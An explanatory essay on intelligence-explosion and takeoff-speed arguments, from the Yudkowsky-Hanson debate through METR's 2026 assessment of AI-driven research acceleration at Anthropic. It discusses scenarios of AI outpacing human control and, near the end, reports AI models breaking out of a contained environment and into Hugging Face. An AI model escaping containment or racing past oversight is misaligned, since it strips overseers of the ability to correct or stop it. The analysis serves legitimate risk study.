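The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson covered all three claims, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky started from the observation that, for almost all of history, whatever produced improvements hardly changed. Natural selection produced ever more elaborate animals, but those animals did very little to improve natural selection. People kept improving their technology with much the same brains as the first farmers.

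Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own program would improve faster and faster, because each gain would also make it better at finding further gains. He compared it to a wheelbarrow that, instead of moving at constant speed, speeds up in proportion to how far it has already travelled, so the distance grows exponentially.

How fast a self-improving AI would advance depends on what Yudkowsky later called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computer chips, faster chips or better algorithms, and the returns are how much extra thinking these provide for the next round. He introduced the idea using the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number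 of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and keeps growing by itself if k is above 1.

Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, released by the fragments of atoms that had already split. Without the late neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and pulled out the control rod a little at a time. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same. He also warned that he used the reactor to explain the concept, not as evidence that AI behaves like uranium.

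Slow work such as building chip factories is AI's counterpart to the late neutrons, and an AI that improves its own code can skip it. Yudkowsky noted that an investment that grows by 0.1% an hour is far better than one that grows a hundredfold in a year, if the owner can keep reinvesting the proceeds. Growth of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year. A self-improving AI would therefore have reason to use up the quick improvements first.

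Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle" because the easy discoveries run out, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a small part. If k is well above 1 and there are no long delays, one AI might improve enormously before anyone else caught up. In his example, it would then work out how proteins fold and use custom proteins to build microscopic factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without any intelligence explosion, so this step needed much less general intelligence than his example suggested, though building the factories would be far harder.

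### Did evolution find intelligence harder and harder to improve?

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI self-improvement would not fizzle out came from human evolution. He put about 3.2 million years between Australopithecus, an early ape-like relative of humans, and Homo erectus, and another 1.8 million between Homo erectus and modern humans. If intelligence became ten times harder to improve at each stage, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Natural selection works by trial and error, yet it did not stall on the way to human intelligence, so he saw no reason to think that competent engineers would stall just above that level.

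He also reasoned that if intelligence got steadily harder to improve, other species should have had time to catch up with the leader. That happened with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none has dominated the rest, but in intelligence humans are far ahead of chimpanzees.

One objection is that competition among human ancestors may have come to depend much more on brains. Selection for intelligence could then have grown strong enough to mask a steep rise in the difficulty of improving it further. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that makes its bearer fitter by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If each improvement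 to the brain had brought only a tiny benefit, nearly all would have disappeared and evolution would have stalled. He conceded that a small gain in intelligence could have brought a disproportionate advantage if everyone wanted the cleverest mate.

Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that there must be easy improvements left. He thought a mind that avoided dead ends, silly ideas and breaks could do the thinking behind scientific discoveries at least a thousand times faster. Hanson objected that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The evolutionary record is reasonable evidence that there was no barrier to improvement below the human level, but much weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could find improvements above it.

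### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expressed the same question as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate at which an AI system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Human researchers supply the design effort at first, but later the AI can contribute more and more of it.

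Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, changes as the AI's intelligence grows.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | constant | steady progress, no explosion |
| Stays the same | proportional to I | exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time |
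| Falls in proportion to 1/I | proportional to I² | hyperbolic growth, with each doubling taking half as long as the last |

Bostrom derived an intelligence explosion from an assumption like the one in the last row. According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's example doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop working at some point, but it illustrates how little time might pass between the first signs of acceleration and an enormous lead.

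Bostrom used the history of computing to argue that improving an AI should get easier as it becomes more capable. He imagined that, before an AI starts to help, a roughly constant amount of human effort doubles its capability every 18 months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. Each doubling then adds twice as much capability as the last for the same effort, which is what falling recalcitrance means. He also suggested some quicker gains, such as letting an AI read the entire Library of Congress or running it on more hardware. Thorstad doubts that these would take it very far, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and has not become superintelligent.

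### Could one project leave everyone else behind?

Hanson accepted that AI could speed up the economy enormously. He thought the speedup would probably come from computer copies of human brains, and Yudkowsky cites his prediction that world output might then double in anywhere from a month to a year. But Hanson doubted that a small team in a basement could produce an AI that would overtake the whole world by itself.

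One of Hanson's examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools, use those tools to build even better ones, and so on. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They were far ahead of their time, but they never became productive enough to outpace everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation for why they didn't pull ahead was that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because tools like the mouse help programmers work without improving their brains.

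Hanson also compared the three times he thought growth had suddenly become much faster: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. Early farmers took over some land, but many of their neighbours copied them. The Industrial Revolution made Britain rich, but other countries soon shared in the gains. He concluded that the winners' advantage shrank each time because ideas had become easier to share. He also argued that because there had been only three such accelerations in all of human history, any particular invention was unlikely to cause another.

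Hanson later made much the same argument. In an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he said that most innovation consists of many small things, with an occasional bigger one (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) treats companies as a kind of superintelligence that already exists and improves only slowly. A company can use its profits and staff to improve its ability to improve, but this rarely lets it take over an industry suddenly. The comparison is limited because a company can't copy its best engineer a million times.

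Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that sharing was crucial. Hominids pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their useful genes never passed into the chimpanzee population. China, by contrast, was growing by about 8% a year when Yudkowsky wrote, against Australia's 3%, because it could easily adopt knowledge that other countries had already produced. The two men disagreed about whether AI projects would be more like species or countries. Yudkowsky thought they would be more like species, since the AI programs of the time had such different designs that one could hardly use parts of another. But he acknowledged that sharing code had made chess programs improve faster, and said this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

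Later developments support parts of both views. Nearly all leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. As Hanson expected, these models also owe more of their ability to vast amounts of text and computing power than to any single insight. But AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, which makes it harder for competitors to copy them.

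*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version of the one-project claim. Supporters of what it calls the dominance doctrine believe that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will become impossible to close. Whether that happens depends on how fast capability grows. If two projects both double their capability every six months, and one is a month behind, the leader is always about 12% ahead. If growth is instead hyperbolic and would become infinite at 18 months, a project with a one-month lead is only 11% ahead after nine months, but it is twice as capable as the other after 17 months and eleven times as capable a few days before the 18-month point. Even then, the lead grows only if the second project can't steal or copy the first one's work.

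Hanson also thought the claimed scale implausible. He estimated that an AI would need to multiply its capacity by more than a hundred billion billion, or about sixty doublings, to go from insignificance to world domination, and Yudkowsky seemed to expect this in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of development first, after which the AI would improve by a factor of between 100 and a million before it could build nanotechnology, and much more afterwards. He added that his argument would still work if the explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after a year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible to keep a project secret for two years.

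### Fast without being abrupt

Ten years later, Paul Christiano took Hanson's side, with more emphasis on what happens before AI reaches its full power. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first. That system would affect economic growth and military power almost as much as the better one. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore appear in a world that very powerful AI had already transformed.

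Christiano proposed a test to distinguish a "slow takeoff", which he expected, from a sudden jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy has recently grown by around 3%. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore mean faster growth than the world has ever seen. Bostrom had used the term differently. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

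Yudkowsky expected much less of a middle stage, arguing in 2013 that a self-improving AI would either get stuck without human help or start improving rapidly, with only a narrow range in between. Fermi's reactor had behaved similarly. Each time his team pulled the rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled, until one last pull made it climb without stopping. But an AI that can't improve itself unaided can still make human researchers more productive, so AI and people together could pass through the middle stage gradually, even if an AI working alone would jump over it.

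AI Impacts looked for past periods in which the world economy failed a version of Christiano's test by doubling without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution counted as gradual under this test. These results favour Christiano only somewhat, because estimates of prehistoric output are very rough and AI could differ from earlier technologies in the way Yudkowsky described. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

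The test is also an imperfect guide to danger. Companies need time to put a new technology to use, so AI might become powerful enough to seize control before it had much effect on output. The test doesn't show who would be in charge, because world output could double in four years whether thousands of companies used AI or one company owned all of it.

By this point the disagreements had become fairly specific.

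| | Does progress accelerate? | Is the change abrupt? | Does one project pull away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | yes | yes | probably |
| Bostrom | yes | probably, in anything from minutes to a few years | probably, at that speed |
| Hanson | yes | partly, with output doubling within months | no |
| Christiano | yes | probably not | probably not |

### Would progress keep accelerating at all?

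Thorstad questions the claim the other four share. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence and that its supporters have not provided it, though he does not say that an intelligence explosion is impossible. They have to show that growth would continue until machines were perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so an explosion would have to be much faster.

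Thorstad's first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields slowed. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly increased its research effort, as each unit of effort became 18 times less productive. Bostrom's assumption of roughly constant effort was therefore wrong for chips.

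Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also slow down as ideas get harder to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast the difficulty grows compared with the number and quality of the researchers. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, the 18-fold increase in research effort was spread over about 21 doublings, or about 15% more effort for each. If AI researchers running on chips twice as powerful could do more than 15% more research, their progress would speed up even as ideas got harder to find. This would not work for drugs, where research productivity fell far more steeply, and we can't assume that AI research will resemble chips rather than drugs.

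Thorstad's second argument against treating chips as a measure of intelligence is that performance improves more slowly than computing power grows. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only steady improvements in performance. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

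Whether an AI's progress looks steady or sudden depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. The intelligence-explosion argument depends on how much better an AI becomes at AI research, which Elo ratings don't measure.

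He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. AI might write code in seconds and still have to wait for experiments, electricity or new chips. Yudkowsky gave a partial answer in his discussion of the nuclear reactor. An intelligent system, unlike uranium held in check by a control rod, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. It could use its existing chips better or rent more of them. That makes bottlenecks less reliable as barriers but doesn't remove them, since even a very clever system may find no substitute for an experiment that takes three months.

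Physical limits would eventually stop any explosion. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a chip can make it overheat. Yudkowsky also expected limits, but thought they were far above the human level, partly because neurons work at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.

Thorstad's warning about extending curves into the future applies to any such estimate. In 1960 a model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Birth rates fell instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion. Still, the population had grown from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. An intelligence explosion could also slow down, but only after it had put AI beyond human control.

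## Is AI now speeding up AI research enough for an intelligence explosion?

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, use a number, r, to compare the growing difficulty of finding new ideas with the growing supply of AI researchers. For years, people could only estimate r from the work of human researchers. In 2026, METR and others began to measure how much AI was contributing.

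### A race between ideas and researchers

The number r is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work an AI does on a given chip, so if it doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far, so doubling it means doing that much again.

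The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Suppose r is 2. One doubling of cumulative effort then produces two doublings of efficiency, so a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the previous one. But twice as many AI researchers are now doing the work, so they finish in 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. For any value of r:

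Length of the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the last doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 2, the second takes about 8.5 months, the third 6 and the fourth 4.2. These periods shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only about 41 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. The first three doublings then take 12, 14.3 and 17 months, and progress keeps slowing down but never stops.

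| r | Each doubling takes | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 25 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long as the last | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but it isn't necessarily sudden. At an r of 1.2, people would have several years to notice the acceleration. The times in the table also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took three months instead of 12, they would all be a quarter as long.

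Software can't become infinitely efficient. A chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second, and even the best possible program needs some minimum number of operations to solve a problem. As software approached that minimum, r would fall below 1 and the explosion would end. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes an estimate of how far software could improve before it reached these limits. Davidson said in a discussion of the paper that he had mainly asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. He called the resulting estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his simulations assumed. The limits would also move if AI helped to design better chips or earned the money to buy more of them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*,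 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat software as only one of three feedback loops.

Most published estimates of r are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. The paper concludes that the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would probably not prevent an explosion, but notes that this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models. The historical data also come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra chips, in which case r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

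### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

One much-debated bottleneck is the computing power that AI researchers would need to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance because researchers design their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, progress requires both, and more thinking alone soon stops helping.

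The difference is large. Suppose chips and labour start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips.

| σ | Research output rises to |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the old level |
| 1 | 10 times the old level |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times the old level |

In the last case, output could never more than double, even with infinitely many researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when staff become more expensive relative to computing power, a company that can substitute computing power for staff will shift towards computing power, and the size of the shift reveals σ. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

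Their first calculation used the total computing power available for research and gave a σ of 2.58. By this measure, researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips, and an intelligence explosion is plausible with a fixed number of chips if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

Their second calculation used as its input the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments, so an explosion would require every discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu found that implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion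 on their own.

The two calculations disagree because they use different prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if it could replace staff. But the best models grew so quickly that a single experiment nearly as large as those models became more expensive relative to staff. The companies kept spending more on computing power even as the price of these experiments rose, so staff probably can't replace it.

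The data can't show which version is right. The authors' only figure for research computing was that OpenAI had reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of large experiments hardly varied in their data, and they warned that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Their staff figures also didn't separate researchers from people in sales or operations.

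Much depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. Human researchers already do this to some extent, so it would ease the bottleneck during an explosion only if AI became better at it than they are.

People could also be the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI might help with only some parts of research, so that human labour limits the rest, and that developers could run short of data or computing power for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI doing the same tasks on fewer chips and AI learning to do tasks that only people could do before. Greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because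 a project still has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, whereas new capabilities reduce the number of those tasks. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it doesn't show whether they would still hold research back if AI did every task.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies rarely let outsiders see the information that would help to answer these questions, but Anthropic gave METR access to some of it in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the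 data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to check the result. Many research decisions, such as which problem to work on, cannot be checked quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

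The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. It is unclear whether the 1.9 is too high or too low.

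The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

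Faster progress alone does not show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers can invent a method like that, and progress may return to its old pace once every company has adopted it.

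METR therefore also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident it was not explained by faster growth in computing power for training. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

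Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily have settled the question.

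The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's central estimate is right, the speedup exceeded Greenblatt's forecast before the year was over.

### How good is AI at the work of research?

If AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, it should be getting better at research tasks that outsiders can test. To measure this, METR records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon.

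In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. The best models had a time horizon of around an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks whose answers METR could check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. They were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

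A constant doubling time, however short, is not yet an intelligence explosion. Time horizons also don't directly measure research speed. A model that completes a day's programming in an hour saves a researcher a lot of time, but less than it seems if the researcher then has to check the program or wait for an experiment.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had averaged from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code doesn't show how good it was or whether it improved a model.

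*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to the disputed point, the ability to choose experiments. Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. To separate judgement from programming skill, each model only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours had passed. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

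The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, so it needed less than half as much to get equally good results. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even at the low end the model was more efficient than the experts. Each attempt by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as a person's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

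This matters to the dispute over computing power because researchers who can get the same result with half the computing can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If AI keeps getting better at reducing the computing needed, a fixed stock of chips will support more experiments each year, which Whitfill and Wu's second calculation doesn't account for.

Sherburn's other result gives less support to an intelligence explosion. The quality of the models' final results kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, even though the models needed much less computing than before to reach a given level.

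TasteVal also gives the models their problems, although Sherburn counts choosing a problem as part of research taste. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that choice. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and treated experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Because the test marks every disagreement as an error, it can't identify a model whose judgement is better than the researchers'. Still, 60% is not much better than chance, which suggests that AI could speed up the measurable parts of research considerably before it helps as much with deciding what to study, including how to make AI safe.

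### From twice as fast to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic assessment, thinks a doubling of progress is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

AI becomes more capable because companies find better algorithms and use more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms and computing power each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

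Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they are equally important and that σ is 1, as in the middle row of the earlier table, where 100 times as much labour produces only 10 times as much research. On that assumption, researchers would need four to nine times as much labour to find algorithms two to three times as fast. After several months of rapid progress the easiest ideas would be gone, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff had informally put the figure at about 12. That agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

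Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many employees would not have the same effect, because they would have to coordinate with each other. She then assumes that better models speed researchers up further, extends the trend in the simplest way, and gets superintelligence within a year. That is earlier than most outside forecasts, including the AI 2027 scenario. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, got a slower result by extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much research it had automated. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

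Both extrapolations assume that the feedback will keep strengthening, which nobody has yet observed. METR compared one recent period with one earlier period, and that comparison would fit either a single, lasting doubling in the speed of progress or the first year of an explosion. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic was moving faster at the end of the year than at the beginning.

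The measurements also do not reveal r. The model in which r decides the outcome assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, but Anthropic still relied on human researchers and used more computing power for training every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September, judged that the productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, although newer systems were probably approaching that level.

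The findings count against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If more thinking were useless without more large experiments, AI researchers could hardly have caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too, and a shortage of chips might start to matter only when AI researchers become far more productive.

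By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to contribute more each month to keep progress at twice its old speed, because ideas get harder to find. If the pace is still about double in late 2027, AI will have improved a great deal but only kept up with the growing difficulty of the research. The case for an explosion will be much stronger if the pace has risen to four or five times the old rate without a matching increase in chips.

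### Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic has had to decide how to interpret the evidence before anyone can run that test. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One of the two ways to meet it is to build a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to doing so.

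The second way is for the company to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It made the decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The company did not name the future models, say how much speed-up it expected from them, or publish its forecasts, so readers cannot judge whether the expectation is reasonable.

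A company has good reason to act on expectations, because a model's test scores come in only after the research that produced it is finished. If the company waits for proof, it will learn of an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had already done so. In August it had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unpublished version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

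Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, its policy calls for the company to record the most important steps in AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and publish reports that outsiders can review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own.

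## How does a fast takeoff change the calculated risk?

Suppose someone reads METR's findings about Anthropic and concludes that an intelligence explosion is much more likely than they had thought. How much their p(doom) should rise depends on how much more dangerous they consider an explosion than slower progress. If E stands for an explosion, the calculation is:

P(doom) = P(E) × P(doom | E) + P(not E) × P(doom | not E)

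Imagine two people, Maya and Tom, who both raise their probability of an explosion from 40% to 70%.

| | Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | p(doom) before | p(doom) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30% | 5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Tom | 10% | 8% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

Maya's starting figure is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. p(doom) moves by the change in P(E) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks, which is 25 percentage points for Maya and 2 for Tom. The news therefore adds 7.5 points to her p(doom) and only 0.6 to his. If both learned that an explosion was impossible, Maya's p(doom) would fall to 5% and Tom's to 8%, so his would then be higher than hers.

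Part of the gap may exist because an explosion guarantees that powerful AI exists, not because it happens fast. Without an explosion, AI might slowly become superintelligent, or progress might stall and AI might never become dangerous. Suppose the risk is 25% in a fast takeoff, 20% in a slow one and zero if AI stalls, and that without an explosion a slow takeoff and a stall are equally likely. The risk without an explosion is then 10%, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points, of which 5 come from speed and 10 from the possibility of a stall.

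### Why speed could add to the danger

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thought that people might well catch and contain AI systems that tried to gain power against their developers' wishes. A serious incident could then lead to product recalls, new laws or an international agreement, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power. A company can withdraw a product in a day, but most of these responses take longer, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for them. If the length of task AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, it will grow 32-fold in the 18 months a government might need to pass a law. If the doubling time were 18 months, the length would only double in that period.

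A fast takeoff also makes warnings less useful. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean misbehaviour by AI that is still weak enough for people to control. He expects more of them from weaker systems, because they are worse at judging what they can get away with. One of his examples is AI breaking out of a contained environment, which OpenAI's models did in July 2026 before they broke into Hugging Face. If AI went from that level to overpowering humanity within a few months, researchers would have little time to find the cause and governments little time to act.

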